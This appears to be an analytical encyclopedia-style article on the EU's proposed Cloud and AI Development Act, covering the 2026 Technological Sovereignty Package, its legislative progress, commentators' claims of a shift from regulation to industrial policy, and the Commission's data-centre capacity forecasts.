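# The Cloud and AI Development Act and the EU's turn from digital regulation to AI industrial policy

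## The EU's digital laws and the package of 3 June 2026

The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) is a draft European Union law on data centres, cloud services and artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 3 June 2026 as part of the Technological Sovereignty Package. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, help European developers of advanced AI, and steer public bodies towards cloud services that are less exposed to foreign control. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the 27 member states, must both approve the draft before it can become law, and either can demand changes.

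Some commentators took the package as a sign that the EU, long known for regulating technology companies, now wants to build a technology industry of its own. Whether they are right depends partly on what the older laws do.

### What the existing laws require

The best known of these laws is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers organisations that handle personal data in the EU, and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there. These organisations need a legal ground, such as consent, to use personal data, and must let people see, correct and in many cases delete the data held about them.

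The Digital Markets Act applies to far fewer companies. It binds only "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the Commission designates because other businesses depend on them to reach customers. A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own products above those of rivals. The law covers cloud computing, but according to the explanatory memorandum of the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the Commission had not yet designated any company as a gatekeeper for its cloud service. In November 2025 it opened investigations into whether to designate two providers.

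Of the EU's digital laws, the Data Act most directly affects the cloud. Most of its provisions have applied since 12 September 2025, according to *Cloud and AI development act* (Marcelin, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament. The law requires cloud providers to make it easy for customers to switch to a competitor and to guard against unlawful transfers of non-personal data out of the EU. It also gives people and firms access to the data their connected devices generate.

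Finally, the AI Act of 2024 regulates companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU, with stricter duties for riskier uses. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. Suppliers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, must test and document them. Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, have separate duties.

All four laws set conditions for doing business in the EU, and authorities can fine companies that break them. None of them requires anyone to build a data centre or provides funding for one. Commission officials write in the memorandum that the Data Act makes it easier to leave a foreign provider but does nothing to create a European alternative. They also point out that the EU's Digital Decade programme, which sets targets for 2030, has a target for edge nodes (small computing sites close to users) but none for data centre capacity.

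### Cloud, compute and industrial policy

Cloud computing means using computers over a network, on demand, instead of owning them. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sorts cloud services by what the customer gets, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) gives examples of each. At the most basic level, customers rent processing power and storage and install their own software. Others rent a platform with ready-made tools for building and running applications. Others use finished applications, such as file managers or videoconferencing.

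All of these depend on data centres, buildings full of servers with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. The industry measures their size by the electrical power they are built to draw, in megawatts or gigawatts. "Compute" is the processing power the servers provide. Developers of large AI models need a great deal of it for training, the stage at which a model learns from data. Running a finished model takes less. A small one may run on an ordinary computer, while a large one needs powerful servers. Companies that do not want to buy such servers rent them through the cloud, which is why the Commission treats cloud policy and AI policy as one subject. Cloud companies that operate on a global scale are called hyperscalers. The main ones in Europe are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are all American.

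Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen industries through money, permits, public purchasing or protection. Regulation, in the sense of the four laws above, sets rules for how companies behave, whoever they are. A government pursuing industrial policy also has a view on which industries should exist on its territory, and often on who should own them. One law can do both, so the legal form of a measure does not determine whether it is regulation or industrial policy.

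### The four parts of the package

Two of the four documents the Commission published on 3 June are draft laws, according to the *Cloud and AI Development Act* entry in the European Parliament's database of EU legislation. The other two are policy papers, which set out the Commission's plans but are not legally binding.

- The Cloud and AI Development Act is the draft law on computing capacity, cloud services and AI.
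- Chips Act 2.0, the other draft law, would revise the EU's existing rules on semiconductors. The Commission wants more investment in advanced chips and more resilient supply chains. It also wants chipmakers to work more closely with the industries that buy from them, so that there is demand for what they produce.
- The Open Source Strategy promotes software whose code anyone may inspect, use and adapt. Its authors put the EU's yearly spending on proprietary American IT products and services at €264 billion, a figure reported by Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington. The Commission plans to support open-source developers through business accelerators and public contracts.
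- The Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in Energy, or energy roadmap for short, deals with the energy that digital technology consumes and with the EU's parallel shift to cleaner energy and digital tools.

The parts overlap. Some measures from the Open Source Strategy reappear as articles of CADA, which would make them binding, and CADA's provisions on energy-efficient data centres follow the aims of the energy roadmap.

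### How CADA is built

The draft has five Titles. Title I contains the definitions and Title V the final provisions, so the substantive rules are in Titles II to IV.

Title II (Articles 3 to 9) covers research and AI. The Commission and the member states would run joint research programmes, called the Cloud and AI Leadership Initiatives, on subjects such as energy-efficient computing and advanced AI. A network of Experience and Acceleration Centres, built from the EU's existing innovation hubs, would support the programmes. Each member state would have to adopt a national cloud and AI strategy within a year of the law entering into force. The Commission could also recognise certain European undertakings as "frontier AI priority projects" and help them obtain compute. There would be further support for industrial AI, for AI in robots and other machines, and for models that serve the public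 sector.

Title III (Articles 10 to 15) deals with data centre capacity. Member states would designate acceleration zones where developers get faster permits and a single contact point for information. The Commission could select data centres as strategic projects for being innovative or sustainable, or for spreading capacity more evenly across the EU. It would also track capacity, demand and the gap between them.

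Title IV (Articles 16 to 44), on autonomy and public purchasing, is by far the longest. Its central measure is a scale of four "Union assurance levels" for how well a cloud service is protected from control outside the EU. National authorities would recognise services at one of these levels, based on a self-assessment for level 1 and an outside audit for the others. Public bodies could buy only services that reach at least level 1, and governments would assess risks to decide which activities need a higher level. When comparing bids, public buyers would also have to give credit for what a bidder contributes to Europe's cloud and AI industry. The remaining articles would let public authorities share spare computing capacity through a "EuroCloud Federation", have the Commission buy cloud services on their behalf, and push them towards open-source software.

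The number of articles is a weak measure of importance, but here it matches lawyers' assessment. Inside Global Tech expected the assurance levels to be the most consequential part of the draft and one of the main points of dispute between Parliament and the Council.

The act needs both of the legal bases that the Commission chose, because it supports an industry and also replaces national rules on permits and purchasing. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to harmonise national rules so that the single market works. Article 173(3) allows it to support the competitiveness of European industry, but expressly excludes harmonising national laws for that purpose.

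### From the Draghi report to the proposal

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, recommended such an act in his September 2024 report on European competitiveness, linking it to a broader case for reducing the EU's dependence on foreign suppliers. The same year, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, gave the task to Henna Virkkunen, the new executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. She also assigned Virkkunen another of Draghi's recommendations, a single cloud policy for public administrations across the EU.

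In April 2025 the Commission published the AI Continent Action Plan, a programme for computing infrastructure, data, skills, the development and adoption of AI, and simpler rules. The plan listed CADA alongside the AI factories and gigafactories, EU-backed sites with high-performance computers for AI. According to Marcelin, the factories and gigafactories would provide machines for training AI models, while CADA would create the conditions for cloud capacity in general to grow.

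A public consultation ran from April to July 2025. In its call for evidence, the European Commission (2025) pointed to a gap between the computing capacity Europe has and what it needs, above all for AI. The Commission received 436 responses, made up of 243 answers to a questionnaire and 193 position papers or other replies to the call. Officials also held more than 100 bilateral meetings, and a consortium led by the consultancy Technopolis Group carried out over 60 interviews and a survey that drew more than 250 replies.

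The consultation had the same three parts as the later draft, covering research, data centres and secure European cloud services. The scope of the cloud part then widened. In 2025 the Commission wrote of European capacity for "narrowly defined highly critical use cases", and respondents suggested defence programmes, public administration and critical infrastructure. The draft of June 2026 would set a minimum standard for nearly all cloud services that public bodies buy, with stricter levels for sensitive activities.

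The hardest question, which predated CADA, was what makes a cloud service "sovereign". Member states had failed for years to agree on a European cybersecurity certificate for cloud services because they disagreed over whether it should include sovereignty requirements. The consultation reopened the argument. The French software company Dassault Systèmes wanted providers to have their headquarters in the EU, representatives of the hyperscalers opposed any such condition, and the German software company SAP saw no need for new rules. Despite these disagreements, the European Council, which brings together the heads of state and government, asked the Commission in October 2025 for an ambitious proposal.

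Szczepanski (2026) reported in *Delays, uncertainty, and expectations* that by 23 March 2026 the proposal had been delayed repeatedly and the Commission had given few details of its contents. On 30 April the Commission sent the final version of its impact assessment, the study of the problem and the options for solving it, to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal body that reviews such studies. The Board gave a positive opinion on 8 May but asked for further improvements. On 19 May Newman (2026) reported in *Google, Amazon, Microsoft face further delay in EU’s cloud and AI development* that the proposal had been postponed again, while debate continued over how the Commission would define cloud sovereignty. The Commission adopted the proposal on 3 June.

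### Where the draft stood in early December 2026

CADA follows the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council have equal say. In Parliament, one or more committees take charge of a proposal and appoint a rapporteur, the member who drafts a report with amendments. The other political groups name shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate on their behalf. The committees vote on the report, and the full Parliament can then confirm or change the result. In the Council, national officials discuss the text in meetings chaired by the country that holds the six-month presidency. The Council's position needs the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Once both institutions have a position, they settle their differences in negotiations with the Commission, known as trilogues, and each then votes on the final text. As a regulation,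 CADA would apply directly in every member state, without national implementing laws.

By early December 2026 Parliament's committees had a draft report, but the full Parliament had not yet taken a position. The Socialists and Democrats had chosen the Italian member Nicola Zingaretti as their shadow rapporteur in July, according to Magenta (2026), in *Zingaretti appointed S&D rapporteur on the European regulation on cloud computing*. The draft report was public by 11 November, when Euronews covered it in *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). Two co-rapporteurs wrote it, and its reference number, CJ18-PR-797430, starts with the letters Parliament uses when committees handle a proposal jointly. On 8 December Cattan (2026), in *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'*, urged members of Parliament to support the co-rapporteurs and not to return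 to the Commission's version.

Meanwhile, the Council had produced two sets of amendments to parts of the draft under the Irish presidency, Cattan reported, but neither was public yet. Ireland's term ends on 31 December 2026, and Lithuania then takes over.

Two advisory bodies also give opinions on the law, but neither can block it. In the European Economic and Social Committee's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, representatives of employers, trade unions and civil society welcomed the aim of reducing dependence on foreign providers, but asked for the financing to be "secured rather than assumed". The European Committee of the Regions represents local and regional governments. René Jansen, a Dutch politician, took on preparing its opinion and held the meeting announced in its *Stakeholder consultation on Cloud and AI Development Act*.

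Trilogues cannot start until Parliament has a position, so they will start in 2027 at the earliest unless its members act within weeks. The draft's deadlines run from the day the law enters into force. If that happens during 2027, the national cloud and AI strategies would be due in 2028 and the Commission's first review of the law in 2032. The Commission hopes to triple data centre capacity in five to seven years, most of which would have passed by the time of that review.

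## The claim that Europe moved from regulating to building

Journalists and trade associations began interpreting the package within hours of its publication. FrenchWeb, a French technology news site, argued most directly that the EU had changed course. It published two articles on 4 June 2026, one on the energy roadmap and one on the whole package.

### FrenchWeb's argument

In its article on the roadmap, *La commission européenne passe d'une politique numérique à une politique industrielle* (2026), FW.MEDIA wrote that the EU had pursued digital sovereignty mainly through regulation over the previous decade. It listed the GDPR, the Data Act, the Data Governance Act (which covers data sharing), the Chips Act and the AI Act. These laws made Europe a "puissance normative", a power that sets standards, but did not create the material conditions for a European AI industry.

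According to the editors, the Commission's answer is to treat AI as industrial infrastructure that depends on energy, compute, data and networks. A company with good engineers and a good model still cannot run a large data centre without a grid connection. The editors therefore compared AI to heavy industry and found the economics of a new AI campus closer to those of a power station or a port terminal than to those of a start-up. Such a site needs a great deal of money before it earns any, and the owner cannot move it if power turns out to be scarce.

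If the comparison holds, the industry's growth depends more on permits, grid planning and long-term finance than on rules about how models behave. The comparison holds better for companies that train large models or run data centres than for the many firms that build applications on rented computers. For those firms AI is still a software business, though the price of compute affects them too.

FrenchWeb saw the "major change of doctrine" in the energy roadmap and called it one of the first practical applications of the Draghi report, in which Draghi argued that regulation alone could no longer close the productivity gap with the United States. The roadmap is not binding, so it is only evidence of what the Commission intends.

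The other article, FW.MEDIA's *L'Europe veut désormais construire la technologie qu'elle régule* (2026), covers the whole package, including CADA, and argues more broadly that the Commission now wants to help build technology as well as regulate it. The article attributes this change to a series of shocks. The pandemic exposed weaknesses in global supply chains, and a chip shortage stopped production in parts of European industry. The energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed the danger of relying on resources that foreign powers control. Finally, the rise of AI made clear how much physical infrastructure advanced technology needs.

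Most of these shocks came years before June 2026, and the EU had already responded to some of them. The Chips Act of 2023 was largely a response to the chip shortage, so it fits poorly in FrenchWeb's list of earlier rules. According to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), the policy paper that introduced the package, the act led to about €80 billion in announced public and private investment, of which projects worth about €52 billion are under way. Another €3.7 billion went into pilot lines, where researchers and companies test new ways of making chips before mass production.

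That is industrial policy by any usual definition. FrenchWeb partly acknowledged this by writing that the older laws also served to secure some critical technological capacities. But its other article presented the successor law, Chips Act 2.0, as the first sign of the new course.

### Other readings of the package

techUK, a trade association for British technology companies, came to much the same conclusion as FrenchWeb. Its commentary, republished as WiredGov's *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package* (2026), has a section headed "From Regulation to Industrial Strategy". It contrasts a decade of rule-making with a package that combines infrastructure investment, changes to public purchasing, funding for innovation and measures on sovereignty. What set the package apart, in techUK's view, was its focus on "building ecosystems rather than regulating individual technologies". The Commission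 wants European data centres to buy European chips, for example, and European AI developers to use both.

techUK has an interest in how the law turns out, because its members would be foreign suppliers under it. It urged the British government to seek recognition as a trusted partner, and warned that cloud providers could face new compliance requirements. It also called the sovereignty framework the most politically significant part of CADA. So although techUK described a turn towards industrial strategy, the part of the draft that concerned it most was a set of rules.

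Other outlets welcomed the change or took it for granted. The Irish Times' *Europe is finally flexing its innovation muscles* (2026) described the package as "a welcome shift from defensive regulation". Later in the month, Euronews' *La loi européenne sur le développement du cloud et de l’IA* (2026) reported a mixed reception for CADA. Euronews argued that tripling the data centre market in five to seven years would be impossible without heavy intervention, and that CADA is such an intervention.

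Isabelle Szczepanski of the French news site Electron Libre had already reached a different conclusion on 3 June in *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* (Szczepanski, 2026). She acknowledged the measures on data centres and research, but thought the act's main effect was to bring digital sovereignty into the law on public purchasing, and she expected that part to dominate the debate. She counted "sovereign" and "sovereignty" 72 times in the proposal's 129 pages and criticised the Commission for not defining the term.

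We can infer from the word count what the drafters emphasised, but little about what the law would do. The missing definition is a more serious criticism. The Commission defined technological sovereignty on the same day, as Europe's ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies while reducing its strategic dependencies, but it did so in the policy paper, which has no legal force. This may not matter for much of the draft, because a public buyer would check whether a service had reached the required assurance level, and each level has its own criteria. It could matter more when governments assess "sovereignty risks" to decide which level an activity needs. Without a shared definition, two governments could choose different levels for similar services, although the Commission plans to issue guidance.

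Some commentators saw the package mainly as a move against American companies. According to Brussels Signal's *EU moves to lock US tech giants out of sensitive cloud market* (2026), the aim was to "wrench control of critical digital infrastructure away from American technology giants". CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, objected on the day of the launch in a statement titled *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026). Both described restrictions on who may sell, which can exist even if no one in Europe builds a replacement.

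Cloud Temple (2026), a French cloud provider that stands to gain from demand for European services, called the package "une politique industrielle par la régulation" (industrial policy through regulation). In this view, the Commission wants a European industry and is using legal requirements to create customers for it. This agrees with FrenchWeb about the goal and with Szczepanski about the method.

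Observers also disagreed about how new this was. Tech Policy Press' *EU unveils sweeping tech sovereignty push balancing autonomy with openness* described the package as formalising a shift already under way in EU institutions and national governments. In the same week, the European Parliament said it would replace Google with the French search engine Qwant as its default. The Netherlands had blocked an American attempt to buy Solvinity, the company that operates the Dutch digital identity system. Neither decision created new computing capacity, so they are better evidence of a wish to depend less on American firms than of a turn to building.

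### What Virkkunen said

Henna Virkkunen presented the package on 3 June with Dan Jørgensen, the commissioner for energy and housing. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen on the tech sovereignty*, they said Europe relies on foreign providers for more than 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure. Virkkunen blamed decades of "borrowing more than building", adopting technology faster than developing it, and consuming more than creating.

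Her contrast was therefore between building technology and buying it from abroad. She did not say that the EU had relied on the GDPR or the AI Act for too long, and she mentioned neither law. FrenchWeb instead contrasts building with regulating, but how heavily a country regulates does not determine whether it builds its technology or imports it.

She also told her audience not to expect the EU to pay for most of the construction. She called public funding a good start but said that "taxpayers cannot foot this bill alone". The Commission would consult member states, the European Investment Bank Group (the EU's public lender) and financial firms on ways to raise more equity for technology companies. Jørgensen's part of the presentation combined regulating with building. He announced a rating scheme for data centres and an AI model for the energy sector that European companies would develop.

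Virkkunen was concerned with control as well as capacity. She told reporters that Europe wanted to make its own choices and avoid "risky dependencies" on one company or country, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune linked her concern to the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, whose email account Microsoft cancelled after the Trump administration sanctioned him. Europeans then began to worry that American services contained a "kill switch".

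Virkkunen used the same phrase when she explained the assurance levels, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. The two highest levels should ensure that nobody can switch a service off from abroad. She said American companies would find it hard to reach level 3 because the US Cloud Act lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when it is stored abroad. But she added that levels 1 and 2 would be enough for most public services. That makes the law sound less restrictive than Brussels Signal's headline does, though how many services end up at the higher levels would depend on national governments.

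The Commission promoted the idea of a turning point. Its *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) called the package a sign of "a major shift in the EU's approach to technology", and EUbusiness (2026) quoted Virkkunen in similar terms. On 11 June, at the Web Summit Rio technology conference in Brazil, she denied that digital sovereignty meant protectionism and said Europe was focused on building its own capacity, according to Arab News' *EU tech chief warns of reliance on US companies*. Boursorama's *IA et dépendance aux technologies américaines* (2026) quoted her call for AI "in our languages, with our content, our values". In a European Parliament debate on 16 June, she spoke of digital independence and long-term technological leadership, according to AK Europa.

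By the end of June, Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had gone further than in her launch speech and made FrenchWeb's claim herself. In *Architects of Our Own Future*, an opinion piece for the Cypriot outlet Politis, she wrote that the package was "moving us from regulation to innovation, from caution to competitiveness". The Lithuanian broadcaster LRT carried a version on 30 June, titled *Kodėl Europa privalo įvaldyti bazines technologijos?* (Virkkunen, 2026). She also qualified the claim, saying that Europe would not do everything itself and would sometimes find it cheaper to work with partners.

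Her endorsement is good evidence of how the Commission wanted people to see the package, but it does not settle whether the claim is true, because any politician presenting a new proposal has reason to call it a break with the past.

### Three claims in one

"Europe has moved from regulating to building" can mean that the Commission's aims changed, that its policy tools changed, or that the older rules are being scaled back. Any of these could be true without the others. A government might pursue a new aim through familiar legal duties, which is how Cloud Temple understood the package. It might also start subsidising data centres while leaving every existing rule in place.

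The claim varied among commentators. FrenchWeb described new aims and instruments, but said only that the Commission no longer confines itself to regulation. techUK expected industrial policy to influence business decisions "alongside traditional regulatory requirements". The Irish Times and Virkkunen's opinion piece came closer to suggesting that the EU was leaving regulation behind.

#### Whether the aims changed

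The best evidence comes from comparing what EU institutions said they wanted before and after June 2026. In its policy paper, the Commission calls for a "rapid shift" from a reactive focus on resilience and risk to a more assertive approach. Taken alone, that supports the claim, but the Commission also describes Europe as dependent on foreign technology "despite years of regulatory leadership and sustained investments", which concedes that the EU was already trying to build things. It also lists leadership in setting technical standards among the requirements of sovereignty, so it still wants to be a standard-setting power.

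If the EU's aims changed, they did so before the package appeared. In April 2025 the AI Continent Action Plan set the goal of tripling data centre capacity. On 22 January 2026 Parliament adopted a resolution on technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure. In its reply, the European Commission (2026) noted that Parliament wanted a comprehensive industrial policy for the whole digital value chain, from semiconductors to the cloud.

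It also matters whether the aim is more computing capacity or less dependence on American companies, because the two goals can conflict. If Amazon built a large data centre in Spain, Europe would have more capacity but would be at least as dependent on Amazon as before. Public bodies could reduce their own dependence by no longer buying from Amazon, but this would not add any servers in Europe. The Commission's decisions when it must choose between the two goals will show its priorities better than speeches that promise both.

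On 16 September Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe did not need to develop frontier AI, the most advanced kind, to gain the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, called this a major shift from 2025, when the official line was that European AI was essential to the continent's independence. Her remark fits a policy of building data centres and using AI widely better than one of building rival models. CADA still includes articles supporting European frontier AI projects. A good test of the Commission's commitment to them will be whether it defends them if Parliament or the Council tries to weaken them.

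#### Whether the instruments changed

One can test this claim by asking what each measure in the draft would make someone do. Some measures would provide money or computing time, speed up permits, or create demand through public contracts. Others would impose duties, audits or conditions for selling. As Cloud Temple's phrase implies, a rule about public purchasing can belong to both groups.

The comparison should also account for programmes that predate the new package. Besides the first Chips Act, the EU already had the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which it and the member states pay for supercomputers, and which now supports 19 AI factories and 13 smaller "antennas" linked to them. Since 2024, governments have also been carrying out a joint European cloud project under special rules for important cross-border investments. The claim is stronger if the new package gives the EU powers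 or funds it did not have before than if it mostly enlarges programmes like these, which would be a change of scale.

Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) pointed out that the headline sums, such as €200 billion for data centres by 2036, are mostly targets for investment that the Commission hopes to mobilise. Most of that €200 billion is supposed to come from private investors. The target reflects how much construction the Commission thinks is necessary, but only budget lines, guarantees and signed contracts can show how much of it public money will support.

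In November Zuzanna Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, argued that the draft's sovereignty rules treat dependence on foreign clouds with the methods of information security regulation, and would probably preserve the status quo. If they are right, part of what commentators took for industrial policy would work much like older EU law and do little for European suppliers. On 27 November LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026) warned that the advantage the draft gives European cloud providers could disappear from the final text.

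#### Whether the older rules are receding

The answer is not in CADA, because the EU is changing the older laws through separate proposals. The main ones are the Digital Omnibus and a companion proposal on AI. According to the European Commission, they would make targeted changes to the AI Act and the GDPR, and the GDPR changes are partly meant to clarify when developers may use personal data to train AI. The Commission also wants to repeal the Data Governance Act, the Open Data Directive and a regulation on the free flow of non-personal data, and to move their key provisions into the Data Act.

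Three fewer laws would not necessarily mean fewer obligations. One would have to compare companies' duties and individuals' rights before and after. "Targeted changes" would need the same comparison, since the phrase could describe a clearer form or the loss of an important protection.

The policy paper gives no sign of a retreat from the rules for large platforms. It credits the Digital Services Act, which makes platforms assess and reduce the risks they create, with ending an era of "entirely unchecked societal impacts". It also praises the Digital Markets Act for challenging imbalances of power in digital markets. But a law can become less effective without being repealed if regulators open fewer cases, settle for weaker remedies or let deadlines slip. The record of investigations, fines and court cases would show whether that is happening. The Commission's inquiry into whether to bring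 two cloud providers under the Digital Markets Act is one case to watch.

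## The compute argument: how large Europe's shortage is

The European Commission's case for building data centres starts from a shortage of compute. Its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) argues that AI is raising demand for computing power faster than companies are adding data centres in the EU, and that the existing ones are clustered in too few places. Prices rise as a result, and the largest cloud companies reserve much of the new space before it opens. Smaller firms pay more, delay their use of AI or run their software on servers outside the EU. Investors prefer countries where they can build faster.

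The first steps of this argument are well supported. Much of the market consists of colocation data centres, whose operators rent space to customers who install their own servers. The Commission expected customers in Europe to take up a record 854 megawatts in 2025, which would exceed the capacity developers added for the third year in a row. In the main markets, 7.4% of space was vacant, the lowest share on record, and the average asking price for a 100-kilowatt lease had risen by 51% since 2022. These figures are only an approximate guide to the EU, because the industry's statistics for "Europe" usually include the UK, and London is one of the largest hubs.

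There is less evidence for the last steps of the argument. Officials write that the shortage "may even lead EU businesses to move overseas", and cite a warning from the French AI developer Mistral that a lack of data centres could hold back AI in Europe. The warning is evidence that one large buyer of compute is worried, but not of how many firms have left. The United States attracted 58% of the world's data centre investment over the past five years, but it is hard to tell how much of that is due to slow European permits, because American cloud companies would probably invest heavily at home anyway. Dublin is a clearer case. The grid operator there has in effect stopped accepting new data centres, and planned projects worth €8–10 billion have reportedly stalled.

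### The size of the gap

The European Commission puts the EU's data-centre capacity in 2025 at 12.4 GW and demand at 15.3 GW, a shortfall of almost 3 GW. The capacity figure covers commercial data centres, whoever owns them, and hyperscalers' own sites make up about 40% of it. Adding public-sector sites would bring the total to 13.9 GW. Both totals exclude data centres that companies run for their own use, which include most high-performance computing sites.

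Gigawatts of electrical power are an imperfect measure of how much computing the EU can do. A hall of ten-year-old processors counts the same as a hall of new AI chips with the same power supply. The consultants who produced the figures estimated that only 12% of EU capacity in 2025, about 1.5 GW, was ready for heavy AI workloads, which need specialised chips, a denser power supply and stronger cooling. They expect that share to reach 64% by 2036. On those numbers, AI-ready capacity would grow by about 26 GW and total capacity by 30 GW.

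The consultants drew up three scenarios. The Commission uses the central one as its baseline, meaning what it expects to happen without new policy. All figures in the table are in gigawatts.

| Scenario | Capacity 2030 | Demand 2030 | Capacity 2036 | Demand 2036 | Gap 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low growth | 24 | 31 | 31 | 43 | 12 |
| Central | 28 | 37 | 42.5 | 61.5 | 19 |
| High growth | 33 | 40 | 60 | 83 | 23 |

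The Commission wants capacity to meet the EU's needs by 2035. In the central scenario, capacity reaches 40.5 GW that year, but the 19 GW gap that officials usually quote is for 2036. In the high scenario, officials put the 2030 gap at more than 13 GW, which appears to be wrong, since demand of 40 GW minus capacity of 33 GW leaves about 7 GW.

### How the consultants made the forecast

The Commission requested the research in 2024 from a group led by Technopolis that also included Wavestone, STL Partners, Kappa Research, Timelex and Open Forum Europe. The full results appeared on 11 August 2026, ten weeks after the proposal, as the European Commission's *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2026). Commentators who judged the draft law in June therefore had to rely on the Commission's account of the findings.

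The annexes in part 2 of the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) explain the method. To estimate capacity, the consultants combined Data Centre Map, a database of sites, with a survey of 100 companies that run 280 data centres. They assumed that every site under construction would be running by 2026, and they spread the capacity of planned sites evenly over 2026 to 2030. For later years, they applied different growth rates to established and newer markets. In the central scenario, they capped data centres at 20% of a region's electricity generation.

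The database gives a launch year for only about a third of the sites, so the consultants could not reconstruct how fast EU capacity had grown. Their assumptions about unfinished sites look optimistic, since officials expect 25–30% of announced projects to face serious delays or cuts. The property consultancy Savills forecast about 13.1 GW for Europe in 2027, whereas the central scenario has 17.9 GW for the EU alone. The second figure is 37% higher, though officials call the two broadly aligned. Some of the difference may come from definitions, but if the consultants were too optimistic about construction, the shortage is larger than the Commission thinks.

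The consultants based their demand estimate on company budgets. In the central scenario, businesses raise their IT spending to 3.7% of turnover by 2032, and their spending on data centres grows by 14% a year until 2030, as it did between 2021 and 2025. Part of this data centre spending goes to modernising older facilities. If those include server rooms that companies run themselves, the consultants counted them in demand but not in capacity, which would exaggerate the gap.

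The present shortfall is also hard to reconcile with the vacancy rate. Demand of 15.3 GW exceeds capacity by 23%, yet 7.4% of the space in the main markets was empty. Some of that space may be in the wrong city or too small for customers' needs. But part of the 3 GW shortfall is probably computing that firms would buy only if it were cheaper or closer, which is a milder problem than being unable to find servers at any price.

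### The EU, the United States and China

According to the European Commission, the EU had about 20% of the world's data centre capacity in 2025 and the United States had 42%, although their economies are of similar size. The EU's share implies a world total of about 62 GW, of which the United States would have 26 GW. That is roughly 7.6 MW per 100,000 people, compared with 2.75 MW in the EU.

Officials also cite a much wider gap for 2022, with 12 megawatts per 100,000 people in the United States and 1 in Europe. But the American figure would mean about 40 GW of capacity in 2022, far more than the 26 GW implied for 2025, so the two comparisons must rest on different definitions. The later comparison is more useful because it measures both sides at the same time, and it suggests that Americans have a little under three times as much capacity per person.

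Electricity use allows a rough comparison with China. According to the European Commission, the International Energy Agency put data centres' consumption in 2024 at 100 terawatt-hours in China and 180 in the United States. The Commission's own starting figure for the EU is 105. The methods differ, and less efficient chips do less computing with the same electricity, so one can say only that China and the EU seem to be of similar size and both well behind the United States.

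The trend is less alarming than officials suggest. Their annexes compare the consultants' forecast that EU capacity will grow by 18% a year until 2030 with a Goldman Sachs forecast of 16% for the world. On these forecasts, the EU's share of the world's compute would rise from 20% to 23% without any new policy, though the EU would still have far less compute than the United States. Yet the officials write that North America and Asia-Pacific will expand faster than the EU and increase their share.

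### What tripling would require

Tripling the 2025 capacity would bring it to 37.3 GW. Capacity would have to grow by about 25% a year to reach that level in five years, or 17% a year to reach it in seven. The extra 25 GW would mean more than 1,800 new data centres at the average size the consultants use, 13 to 14 MW.

The Commission's documents give different deadlines for tripling capacity. In the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the Commission promised to do it within five to seven years, or between 2030 and 2032. In June 2026 it still gave itself "the next five-to-seven years", which now means between 2031 and 2033. Unless the Commission is still counting from April 2025, the deadline has slipped by 14 months. The impact assessment has a stricter objective, to "at least triple" current capacity by 2030. Tripling it would about meet the demand that the consultants expect that year.

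FrenchWeb cited the central scenario's rounded figures, a rise from 12 GW to 28 GW by 2030. That is growth of about 18% a year, slightly faster than a seven-year tripling requires. If it continued, capacity would reach 36 GW around the middle of 2031, within the Commission's deadline and without a new law, so the target would add little to what the market was already going to build.

But the consultants expect growth to slow to about 7% a year after 2030, as good sites and available power become scarcer and finance more expensive. The next table compares their central forecast, in gigawatts, with the path the European Commission expects under its preferred measures for data centres. According to the Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026), these measures are mainly rules and financial support that national governments would put into practice.

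| Year | No new policy | Preferred measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 28.1 | 33.2 |
| 2031 | 31.3 | 38.4 |
| 2032 | 34.0 | 43.4 |
| 2033 | 36.4 | 48.0 |
| 2034 | 38.6 | 52.2 |

Capacity would pass 37.3 GW, triple its 2025 level, in 2031 with the measures and in 2034 without them. Even with the measures, the Commission would miss its 2030 objective by 4 GW.

The target depends heavily on the base year. If "current capacity" means the 15.1 GW forecast for 2026, the target rises to 45 GW. The preferred measures would then meet it in 2033, just within seven years, and the market alone would not meet it by 2036.

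All of this depends on an assumed effect. Officials raised average growth for 2025 to 2036 from 12% to 15% a year and worked out the benefits from there, without calculating how many extra data centres faster permits would produce. The consultants' high scenario has the same growth rate and almost the same capacity, but in it governments and companies have invested so much in electricity grids that power no longer limits construction. CADA would not bring about that investment, and the Commission relies on separate legislation to improve the grids. The three years are therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast.

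### Which computing has to be close by

A shortage of data centres in the EU matters less for tasks that companies can run elsewhere. Training a large model can take months of uninterrupted calculation on thousands of processors in one place. It makes little difference whether data takes a few milliseconds or a tenth of a second to arrive, so developers can train wherever power and chips are cheapest. Delay matters more when running a finished model, known as inference, because a user is waiting for the result. In its 2025 call for evidence, the European Commission contrasted the large central sites needed for training with more decentralised cloud and edge computing.

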